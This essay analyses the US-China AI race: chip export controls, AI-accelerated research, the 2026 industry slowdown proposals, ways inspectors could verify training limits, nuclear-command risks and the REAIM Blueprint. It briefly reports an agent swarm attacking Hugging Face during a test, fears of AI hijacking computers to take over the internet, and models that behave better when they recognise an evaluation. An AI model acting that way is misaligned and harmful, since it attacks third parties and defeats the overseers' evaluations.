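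The last route is access to chips. The United States cracked down on smuggling in late 2025, and Chinese developers turned to renting Nvidia chips in foreign data centres. Moonshot, whose Kimi K3 was one of China's strongest models of 2026, got most of its Nvidia computing power this way. Since 19 November 2026, a Commerce Department rule has required licences for data centres in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil that host advanced chips for Chinese users. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but The Business Times reported that it expects to need a year or more if it loses all its foreign computing power.

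If these restrictions hold, the lead should grow. DeepSeek's researchers thought it could reach nine months if they could no longer use distillation at all. These forecasts come from companies under pressure and from anonymous sources. The companies may still get around the rules, for example by renting chips through intermediaries.

The restrictions may also shorten the lead in the long run. Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) cites experts who think the curbs give Beijing another reason to speed up work on its own chips. Chan believes export controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term but may accelerate Chinese chipmaking later. Nvidia had at least 90% of China's AI chip market before 2023, but Chinese chips had 41% by 2025.

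### How a lead could grow

AI that helps to build better AI could widen the lead, although until recently most people who discussed the lead assumed that it would shrink as knowledge spread. The country with the best models would also have the best help with AI research. It could keep those models private, so that rivals could not distil them by training their own models on the outputs, and its larger supply of chips would let it run more of them.

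The strongest evidence that this has begun is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent AI evaluator, spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal test results, compute, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

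The estimate is uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and that it fell to 1.4 when METR included other laboratories' models. Tasks with clear answers may also be easier to speed up than the rest of research. METR said that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it. Anthropic said it did this because the information could accelerate other developers, so it evidently thinks some of its lead consists of knowledge that rivals could copy.

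Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, considers what would happen if the acceleration compounded, with each generation of models speeding up work on the next. A naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over that period, but the process could still run short of chips, electricity or good ideas.

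Faster progress also changes what a lead in months means. The first row below is the starting point of the previous section's illustrative model, with one unit equal to a month's progress at the original American pace. The other rows show what happens if AI doubles the speed of research in one country or both, while copying still closes a tenth of the gap each month:

| Own monthly progress | Gap in capability | Time China needs to reach today's American level |
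|---|---|---|
| US 1, China 0.4 | 6 units | 6 months |
| US 2, China 0.4 | 16 units | 8 months |
| US 2, China 0.8 | 12 units | 6 months |

In the last row, China is still six months behind, but the difference in capability has doubled, so the leader's advantage can grow even when the gap in months stays the same. The model assumes that copying works as well as before, so a leader that kept its best models private would gain more than the table shows.

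### What a lead buys

The most ambitious theory is that the first country to reach some decisive capability would gain lasting power. It might disable an enemy's networks or weapons, or develop new technology too quickly for anyone to catch up. Besides building a better model, the leader would have to recognise the capability, turn it into something usable, and act before the follower reached the same point or found a defence. The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 until the first Soviet test in 1949, but it neither prevented that test nor forced Soviet troops out of Eastern Europe. An eight-month monopoly looks much weaker, unless AI research moves so fast that eight months brings several generations of progress.

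Another theory is that countries gain more from using AI widely than from having the best model. Chan concludes that the winner will be the country that best turns AI into broad economic and social gains. On his evidence, the United States could lead in models while losing ground in adoption. Chinese models have passed American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and Airbnb's customer service relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. Price helps explain the appeal of Chinese models. CAISI found that on five of seven benchmarks, DeepSeek V4 cost less to use than an American model of similar ability.

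Downloads are free, however, and American companies earn far more from their models. Open models also make it harder for any country to lock customers in, which was the fear behind Lehane's warning about Chinese systems abroad. A company that downloads Qwen can run it on its own machines and replace it later. Lock-in is probably a greater danger when a foreign company also supplies the chips, cloud service and technical support.

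On a third view, a lead is most useful as time for safety work. A country eight months ahead could spend three of them on tests and security and still be ahead, at least if the delay did not slow later research. But the lead belongs to several competing companies. Four American developers were within 25 points of each other on Arena in March 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Anthropic was first, eight points ahead of xAI and 39 ahead of the best Chinese model. If Anthropic alone had paused for three months, its American competitors would probably have overtaken it before any Chinese developer did. Using the national lead for safety work therefore requires an agreement among the companies or a rule that applies to all of them, which gives people who value the lead a reason to support regulation.

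### Is China running the same race?

Chan told the committee that China's policymakers are aiming for a technology that will improve many industries and services, rather than for AGI. He described China as "running several different AI races", for efficient models, wide adoption and AI in physical machines. The government's AI Plus programme promotes the use of AI in manufacturing, healthcare and education, and robotics is a priority of the latest Five-Year Plan. The Chinese company Unitree says it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

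Beijing's discouragement of H200 purchases supports this account, because a government whose overriding goal was to reach AGI first would have wanted every good chip available. Beijing was already promoting Chinese chips by the time Trump agreed to the sales, according to an Associated Press report, *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). Parekh reports that Nvidia announced in November 2026 that it was halting all sales to China, where the government had been blocking imports of its products.

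Chinese companies have not always shared the government's priorities. DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about achieving AGI, and Moonshot's developers wanted Nvidia's chips enough to rely on foreign data centres. China's modest aims may also partly result from scarcity. Chan himself attributes the focus on efficiency and adoption to limited compute and capital as well as to policy. A government that cannot win a race for the largest models has good reason to emphasise other contests, and it could change its priorities once Chinese factories produce enough advanced chips.

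### Why a thin lead supports both sides

Supporters of regulation say a lead of a few months is not worth sacrificing safety for. Opponents say the lead is too thin to allow any delay. Both can be right because they are talking about different terms in the break-even condition. A thin lead raises Δp, the amount by which a rule increases the chance of losing the lead. If leads are also short-lived, the harm of losing one (L) is small because the country that falls behind can soon catch up.

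Suppose one country will reach a decisive capability first, and the current leader's forecast lead at that moment follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of six months. If the expected lead is eight months, a one-month delay lowers the leader's chance of being first from 91% to 88%. If the expected lead is three months, the same delay lowers it from 69% to 63%, about twice the drop. For someone who believes in a decisive capability, L stays large however quickly leads normally disappear, so a thin lead strengthens the case against delay.

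If the AI race is a long competition over adoption, no single month decides the outcome. A developer would lose some sales during a 30-day review, but customers who chose a Chinese model in the meantime could often switch back.

The two beliefs also lead to different expectations of China. If China mainly wants efficient factories and its own chips, it has less reason to exploit an American pause, and it would give up relatively little in a deal on the most dangerous systems. If it privately shares the belief in a decisive capability, a deal would be worth more to both countries but harder to trust.

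## Could rivals agree to hold back?

If a government refuses to slow down only because its rival would carry on, it has a reason to seek a limit on both. Supporters of joint limits accept much of the race argument, including the claim that a country can lose by holding back alone, but they conclude that the United States and China should hold back together.

They want this for different reasons. Coxon, the former Anthropic researcher, fears a loss of control that would hurt both countries. Brands wants the United States to hold back only if China does too. Graylin thinks the race is largely a misunderstanding, because he doubts that China is rushing to build AGI. If he is right, the two governments could achieve a lot just by telling each other credibly what they plan to do. But even if they understood each other perfectly, they would still compete for customers and military strength.

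The strongest reply is that a rival may promise to slow down and then cheat, which would leave the country that kept its word worse off than if it had signed nothing. The temptation to cheat depends on the chance of getting caught. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, mutual restraint is worth 3, undetected cheating 4, and mutual racing 1. If the other side detects cheating with probability d and goes back to racing at once, cheating is worth 4 − 3d on average, which is less than 3 once d exceeds one third. Inspectors could therefore miss some violations and still deter cheating, but they would have to catch the others early. If AI is speeding up AI research, six months of secret work may help a cheater more than it once did, so the same inspections would deter less.

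### The slowdown debate of autumn 2026

In July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter asking the US government for tools to slow AI development if necessary (Stan, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, 2026). The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group that forecasts AI development, went further and called for delaying superintelligence until 2040 (Axios, *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*, 2026).

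On Saturday 12 September, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX joined in, all endorsing a slower pace within nine hours, as Berkowitz (2026) described in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Amodei (2026) gave the most detailed plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones.

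Two things had changed his mind. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a test. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm, just as badly behaved, could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
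2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to the first step. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) explains that evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops. The second step may need the government's help, because competition law usually forbids rival companies from agreeing to hold back a product.

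The plan depends on the third step more than Amodei suggests. He hoped to gain an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and he said coordinated pacing need not sacrifice the American lead. But he says that lead is rarely more than six to 12 months. If American companies slowed down by a year or two, they would lose all of it unless Chinese developers also slowed down or export controls and better security held them back.

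Domestic obstacles are large too. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, cited competition, the profit motive and resistance from Trump. Anthropic and OpenAI were both heading for very large stock market listings, though OpenAI said it would not go public in 2026 while it worked on safety. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei about the dangers of a commercial race but objected to letting the industry regulate itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning that race. A slowdown that preserves every company's position benefits the leader, and a Chinese official could make the same objection to an American proposal.

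The White House responded to the idea of a limit on speed with a voluntary accord instead, which six companies signed in late September. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord may make the companies more careful, but it leaves each as worried about its competitors as before.

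### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had slowed down without waiting for an agreement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the company had moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Smaller-scale research continued. In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Roger Dearnaley pointed out that Anthropic was also moving many researchers from capabilities to safety.

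Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", given how close the companies are. By his figures, it is between an eighth and a quarter of the usual American lead over China. But in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about a twentieth of the 42 days Anthropic gave up.

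A company that delays can lose its lead while barely postponing a dangerous capability. Suppose one company would reach that capability on 1 June and its closest competitor on 4 June. If the first company starts six weeks late, it falls behind its competitor, but the capability arrives only three days later. A company that keeps running smaller experiments during the delay also loses less than six weeks of progress, because it can use what it learns in the next model.

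The estimate is therefore good evidence that one company can do little to slow the field by postponing one training run. It has little bearing on a six-week pause by every leading developer, which in the example would delay the capability by the full 42 days. It also does not measure what Anthropic does with the time. Better security could prevent theft of the model, and better alignment could prevent an accident, even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same date. Finally, the figure is a median from a forecasting model, so it may not reflect a small chance of a much longer delay.

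Opponents and supporters of regulation can both find some support in the estimate. If the delay barely changes when dangerous capabilities arrive, it probably does little harm to the country's position, regardless of its effect on Anthropic's position.

Amodei still rejects a full pause as infeasible, and as undesirable because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He also believes developers can build AI safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts this optimism more than he argues for it. Even so, one of Amodei's five principles for legislation is a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Such a limit would slow American companies far more than a six-week delay at one of them, so China's response would matter much more.

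### What inspectors could check

To enforce a joint limit on training, inspectors would have to find out how many advanced chips a country has, where they are, what they are computing, and what the resulting models can do.

Chips are the easiest thing to count. Few factories can make the most advanced ones, so a registry could follow each chip by serial number from the factory to a data centre. China's use of smuggled chips shows how some could escape the registry. It would also miss chips made in a factory that inspectors could not enter, and China is expanding its own production.

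Large data centres are hard to hide because they need so much electricity and cooling. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the July version of the FRONTIER Act, would take 90 days on about 32,000 good Nvidia chips from 2023, each managing roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. With cooling, the chips would draw about 45 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of homes. Satellites can photograph the buildings, power lines and cooling equipment. But the same run spread over a year would need only 8,000 chips and 11 megawatts, and a site that size would be easier to disguise as an ordinary industrial one.

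Inspectors who find a data centre can't tell from that alone what it is used for, because the same chips can train a model, run a finished model for customers or forecast the weather. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check. Each chip would occasionally store a short digital fingerprint of the model it was working on, and the developer would keep a record of the data, code and settings used in each large training run. Inspectors would pick chips at random, read their fingerprints, and rerun short stretches of the declared training to see whether the results matched the fingerprints.

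If 1% of the chips at a site were working on a secret training run, inspectors who checked 300 chips at random would have a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one of them. But inspectors can only sample chips they know about. Both countries would also have to trust the computers that inspectors used to rerun the training, because those computers would briefly hold a developer's secrets.

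Testing the finished model is simpler, provided the developer hands over the right one. Inspectors could ask it to find security flaws or help design a weapon, then compare the results with an agreed limit. A developer might cheat by submitting a weaker version, and some models behave better when they recognise a test. Amodei's embedded evaluators could help with both problems because they would see the training as well as the finished model. He compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks, but a bank supervisor works for a government that can punish the bank. The host country would suspect a Chinese evaluator at Anthropic, or an American one at DeepSeek, of spying.

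A joint limit on compute would also go out of date, like fixed thresholds in national laws. As researchers find more efficient methods, developers need fewer chips to build a model of the same ability, so the two countries would have to keep lowering the limit.

### Weapons software and nuclear command

A limit on military AI is much harder to check because the forbidden part is usually software. A drone that waits for a soldier's approval can look identical to one that does not. Even if an inspector read the drone's code and confirmed that it waits, its operators could install a different version the next morning. An army that was obeying the limit would also have good reason to refuse the inspection, since anyone who knows how a weapon recognises its targets can work out how to fool it.

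Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that warn of an attack and carry orders to nuclear forces, are among the hardest cases. A state relies on them to retaliate after a surprise attack. If a rival knew how warnings and orders travelled, it would know what to jam or destroy first. States therefore keep even the outlines secret. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter that could help pass on launch orders if an attack killed the leadership, and the Western public learned of it only in the 1990s.

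Inspectors would also have trouble deciding what to look for, because AI can be used in the steps before a launch order even if a human gives the final order. A president with ten minutes to decide and only a computer's summary of the satellite data has only limited control over the decision. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the alarm was false. Petrov had no authority to launch weapons, so a promise that covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons would allow a government to replace him with software.

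A promise to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons may need less checking than a limit on AI training. Few leaders want a machine to be able to start a nuclear war without them, so there is little to gain from breaking the promise. By contrast, a developer that secretly exceeded a training limit could gain a commercial or military lead.

### Two arms control precedents

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 worked because it banned only tests that each side could detect for itself. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. A test in the air spreads radioactive dust that other countries can collect, so cheating would have been almost impossible to hide. Underground tests were harder to tell from earthquakes. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, the Soviet Union offered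 two or three, and the negotiators left underground tests out of the treaty.

Under the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, which greatly reduced fallout. But the United States and the Soviet Union held more tests after the treaty than before it, all of them underground. France and China did not join, and tested in the atmosphere for years afterward. An AI agreement that limited only the largest training runs could similarly stop the most visible activity while developers put more effort into whatever it left out, such as giving finished models more compute when they run.

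The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, went much further on paper, banning the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it had no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped launch the treaty and then secretly expanded its weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people, many of them at a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992.

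Some of the Soviet scientists later said they had assumed that the Americans were cheating too. The United States had given up its own programme in 1969, but without inspections it had no good way to convince them of that. So mistrust can help to break an agreement even when one side keeps it.

Soviet cheating did the United States little military harm, because American nuclear weapons still deterred an attack. A country that kept an AI agreement might have no such protection if its rival secretly reached a decisive capability. Anyone who expects such a capability has a strong reason to oppose an unverified limit on training. The most promising limits are on activities that are hard to hide, as atmospheric nuclear tests were, such as training runs that need a power station's worth of electricity. A military program that a small team adapts from an existing model is harder to detect, much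 as a germ weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine plant from outside.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Presidents Biden and Xi reached the first Chinese-American agreement on military AI at the level of heads of state in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and said that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The United States, Britain and France had already made a similar nuclear commitment in 2022, so the new development was China's commitment, which came two months after it declined to endorse the REAIM text in Seoul.

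The two leaders did not set up inspections or define "control". Their statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the warning systems that inform that decision. Even so, each government could later hold the other to the statement.

Presidents Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, and AI was on the agenda at both autumn meetings. Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) that the governments had agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though some experts valued the working groups, which could stop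 problems from escalating.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two accounts of the AI agreement, neither of which commits anyone to slow down. The accounts are almost identical, but the White House wrote "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI.

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue, planned for Shenzhen, would have the countries share methods for testing models and give them a channel to warn each other of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported. These gaps matter because the first people to know about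 an accident will probably work for a company, and they may prefer to keep it quiet.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against the security risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The same day, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that he opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). He could still want a deal with China alone, but a government that thinks all limits on AI are harmful has little reason to seek one.

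The broadest commitment came to light the next day, when Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes well beyond the nuclear promise of 2024, but its meaning is unclear. It could require a human to approve every shot, or only to switch the system on. Under the second reading, neither army would give anything up, so the agreement is weak evidence that either is ready to accept slower weapons.

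Trump and Xi did not settle their disputes over AI chips and export controls, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. On the day they met, an American rule on foreign data centres that rent advanced chips to Chinese users was taking effect. Analysts cited in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) saw the new chip curbs as one of the main threats to the thaw in relations.

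Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety and to keep its export controls. For Americans who worry about cheating, the controls would make a slowdown safe. To China, the same offer can look like a request to stop while behind. Negotiators could try a deal that lets China buy more chips if it allows inspectors to check how its developers use them. The United States would give up part of its largest advantage, and China would have to open its data centres to foreigners.

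## The 2024 Blueprint for Action and China's refusal to endorse it

The Blueprint for Action would have required far less of China than a bargain over chips or training runs, in which both countries would have to give something up. It would not have imposed inspectors, limits on China's developers or new legal duties. China had endorsed a milder text at the first REAIM summit in The Hague, 19 months before it declined to endorse the Blueprint in Seoul. Comparing the two texts shows which commitments were new to China.

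### The Hague Call to Action

The REAIM summits go back to 2021, when a motion in the Dutch parliament urged ministers to pursue a treaty on autonomous weapons, according to DutchNews' *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023). The government instead organised a broader, less formal summit with South Korea as co-host. About 2,000 delegates from governments, businesses, universities and campaign groups attended it in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023. At the end, the Government of the Netherlands (2023) announced a joint Call to Action and a Global Commission to work out how states should define and govern military AI.

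Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* counted 57 states that agreed to the Call, including every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia. A Reuters report in the South China Morning Post, *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*, put the number above 60 and named the United States and China among them. Israel declined, according to Ynet (2023).

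The Call (REAIM, 2023) requires little of its endorsers, and none of its 25 points mentions nuclear weapons. Endorsers recognise that they cannot fully foresee the effects of military AI. They agree to work to keep humans responsible and accountable for decisions, stress the importance of safeguards and human oversight, and invite states to write national strategies. Under the most detailed point, armed forces should collect, share and delete data lawfully and control its quality from the early design phase.

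Point 8 contains a short version of the race argument. Endorsers recognise that failing to adopt AI in time "may result in a military disadvantage", and that adopting it too early, without enough research and testing, may cause inadvertent harm. China and the United States both accepted that delay and haste carry military risks, without having to decide which risk was greater.

### The summit in Seoul

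South Korea held the second summit on 9 and 10 September 2024, with the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and the United Kingdom as co-hosts. The mix of hosts was meant to keep any one country from dominating, according to DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* (2024). Regional consultations took place in the first half of the year, with workshops in Singapore, Istanbul, Nairobi and Santiago and an online meeting for Europe and North America. RSIS's *The REAIM “Blueprint for Action” Needs Skin in the Game* (2025) credits these consultations with giving smaller and poorer countries a voice.

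China sent a government delegation to the summit, and a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing brought Chinese experts at the invitation of South Korea's foreign ministry. The centre also ran its own session on the risks of military AI, with speakers from Anthropic, Peking University and the UN's disarmament research institute, as CISS (2024) reported.

In closing the summit, South Korea's foreign minister called the Blueprint "our collective answer to the Call to Action" (Cho (2024), in *Closing Remarks by H.E. Cho Tae-yul*). The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that the first summit had been more about shared understanding and that states were now "getting more towards action", but the Blueprint's text provides only limited support for his claim.

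### What endorsers agree to

REAIM's *Responsible AI in the Military Domain* (2024) contains the Blueprint's 20 paragraphs, in three parts.

In the first part, on peace and security, endorsers recognise that AI could make armed forces more precise and help to verify arms control, but could also contribute to an arms race, miscalculation or escalation. They list five uses that may need particular attention: weapons, decision-support systems for combat, cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations. They also want controls that stop "irresponsible actors", a term they don't define, from acquiring harmful military AI.

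Most of the substance is in the second part, on putting responsible AI into practice. Its strongest word, "must", appears twice, both times about obeying the law, which states already had to do. Endorsers acknowledge that responsibility can never pass to a machine and that "appropriate human involvement" is needed, including measures on "human judgement and control over the use of force". Each army can decide for itself what is appropriate, so approving an hour of automatic missile defence in advance could plausibly meet this standard.

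The Blueprint's introduction states that risks need to be "identified, assessed and addressed", but the paragraphs that follow contain no method, threshold or timetable for doing so. DW therefore overstated the document's content when it wrote that the Blueprint examines what risk assessments must be made.

The paragraph on confidence-building encourages states to exchange information, reduce risks and develop legal reviews of new systems. Such reviews are already compulsory for parties to the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, because Article 36 requires them to determine whether a new weapon would be illegal. China has been a party since 1983, while the United States has never ratified the protocol. RSIS points out that few countries have the capacity to carry out these reviews, and that general-purpose software is harder to review than a missile.

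The third part concerns future governance, including data. Endorsers acknowledge that they "need to engage in further discussions" on how to collect, store and delete data. This is weaker than the point on data in the Hague Call, which China had accepted, so the Blueprint was not stricter than the Call on every point.

Several provisions are technical. They cover safeguards against malfunction and bias, outputs that people can explain and trace, cybersecurity, and rigorous testing. Others cover what people and institutions do, such as training staff, holding commanders accountable and writing national strategies. The technical provisions set no threshold that a system must meet. The Blueprint does not limit the capability or training of AI systems, and it does not prohibit any type of weapon.

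Three of the Blueprint's 20 paragraphs begin with the word "commit". In the first, endorsers commit only to further discussions on measures such as test protocols and national oversight. In the other two, they commit to cooperate in building countries' knowledge of military AI and to continue the dialogue. A government could keep all three commitments without changing the software in any weapon.

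The Blueprint also addresses the fear of falling behind. In paragraph 12, endorsers stress that work on responsible AI can proceed alongside research, development, experimentation and innovation, and does not "hamper" them. In paragraph 18, they call for a "flexible, balanced, and realistic approach". Few if any sentences in the Blueprint, read literally, would delay an army's adoption of AI. The most likely exception is the phrase about control over the use of force, which could cause delay if other governments later insisted on a strict reading.

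RSIS regretted that the Blueprint came with no guidance on implementation, no institution and no money. It suggested that each co-host lead a working group on one subject. Brekelmans wrote after the summit that there were still no agreed principles. He thought the world needed them partly "to confront countries that break rules".

### The clause on nuclear weapons

Fortune's headline for the best-known account of the Blueprint, *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024), is misleading. The Blueprint prohibits nothing, and it is a broad document whose nuclear clause takes up only part of one paragraph. The story itself, by the news agency AFP, was accurate. It described the text as a non-binding declaration that set out no punishment for violations.

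In that clause, endorsers stress that human "control and involvement" matters especially in every action "critical to informing and executing" a state's decisions about using nuclear weapons.

The word "informing" extends the clause beyond the launch decision to the work that leads up to it, such as judging whether a missile warning is real, which was Stanislav Petrov's job in 1983. The promise Xi made with Biden in Lima two months later is narrower than the one China had declined, because it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Blueprint's wording is still loose, since nobody defined "critical" or "involvement".

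The wording came from the United States, which had put the same clause in its own draft declaration in February 2023, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say*. The United States, Britain and France had used almost identical words in a joint statement the year before. *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (Depp, 2024) explains that the clause had disappeared from the American declaration by November 2023 because many of the states that the United States wanted as signatories felt that agreeing to constrain nuclear weapons would legitimise the weapons.

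The clause returned in the Seoul text with the added words "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons", which were probably meant to reassure the governments that had objected before.

### How the American declaration differs

The United States unveiled its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the Hague summit, on the day that states agreed the Call to Action. According to Depp, no other country publicly joined it at first, and the draft essentially restated existing American policy. After negotiations over the wording, Vice President Harris announced on 1 November 2023 that 32 states had endorsed a new version. That number had risen to 54 by March 2024, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). DailyAI's *31 Countries endorse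 US guardrails for military use of AI* reported that China and Russia were not on the November list.

Like the Blueprint, the American declaration is non-binding, but its ten measures are more specific, and its endorsers state that they will implement them. *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Steene and Jenks, 2023) contains the text and a commentary. Steene, a Pentagon official, helped develop the declaration. Under the declaration, every military AI system should have explicit, well-defined uses, and its developers should test it rigorously throughout its life. Armed forces should have safeguards against failure, such as a way to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly. Senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of any system with high-consequence applications.

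| | Hague Call to Action, February 2023 | American declaration, November 2023 | Blueprint for Action, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Testing** | A warning against adopting AI without enough of it | Rigorous tests across a system's life | Further discussion of test protocols |
| **Failures** | General safeguards | Safeguards such as a way to switch systems off | Safeguards to reduce malfunctions |
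| **Nuclear weapons** | No clause | No clause in the final version | Human control and involvement |
| **United States** | Endorsed | Wrote and endorsed | Endorsed |
| **China** | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

The American text would do more to change how an army builds its systems, but foreign governments could not check whether it had. Under one measure, a country's own defence personnel should be able to audit how developers built a system. Steene and Jenks explain that this does not extend to anyone outside that country's defence establishment. Endorsers also promise to release "appropriate information" about what they have done, and each decides what is appropriate.

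Joining would therefore have exposed few Chinese secrets, but it would have meant publicly adopting rules that the Pentagon had largely written for itself. The Blueprint had the support of five host governments and drew on a round of regional consultations, but China still declined to endorse it.

### Who endorsed the Blueprint

The Japan Times (2024) reported that 60 of the 96 participating countries had endorsed the Blueprint on the summit's final day. South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs then gave the number as 61 in *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024), and Palayer and Bruun (2025) later counted 63 in the SIPRI Yearbook 2025. Late endorsements may explain these small differences, since the Blueprint invites more states to join.

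Reports also differ on how many countries held back. If 96 countries attended and 61 endorsed the text, 35 did not, but DW reported that some 30 countries sent a government representative and did not back it. The 96 probably includes a few countries represented only by academics, companies or campaigners. The South Korean ministry reported government representatives from "over 90 states" at the ministerial meeting, which fits 61 endorsers and about 30 others.

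The United States, Britain, France, Germany and Ukraine endorsed the Blueprint. China, India and Israel attended but did not endorse it. The Blueprint's clause on human control of nuclear weapons repeated a promise that the United States, Britain and France had already made in 2022. China, India and Israel, which also have nuclear weapons, had not made that promise. In Southeast Asia, only Singapore, Brunei and the Philippines had endorsed the text by January 2025, according to RSIS.

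Giacomo Persi Paoli of the UN's disarmament research institute called the Blueprint an incremental step. He warned that going "too fast, too soon" could lead many countries not to engage at all.

Russia did not refuse to endorse the Blueprint in Seoul, because it was not invited to the summit. AFP and Reuters both reported that it was excluded because of its invasion of Ukraine. The Korea Times' *Global summit in Seoul calls for guardrails for military use of AI* (2024), published as the summit opened, added that the organisers had left Russia out for the second time running. The Japan Times nevertheless listed Russia with China and Israel among the participants that refused to back the text. Russia might well have refused if asked. In the 2024 CCW talks, Palayer and Bruun note, it was one of the few states that would not agree to rule out weapons whose behaviour nobody can reasonably anticipate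 or control.

Some later reports also misstate China's record. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, from February 2026, says China endorsed neither of the texts from the two earlier summits, but it declined only the Seoul text of the two.

### What China said

AFP asked the Chinese embassy in Seoul for comment on the day the summit ended and got no immediate reply. The foreign ministry commented on the summit the next day, 11 September, at its regular press conference. A reporter from the Chinese broadcaster Dragon TV noted that China had attended and asked for details, without mentioning the Blueprint.

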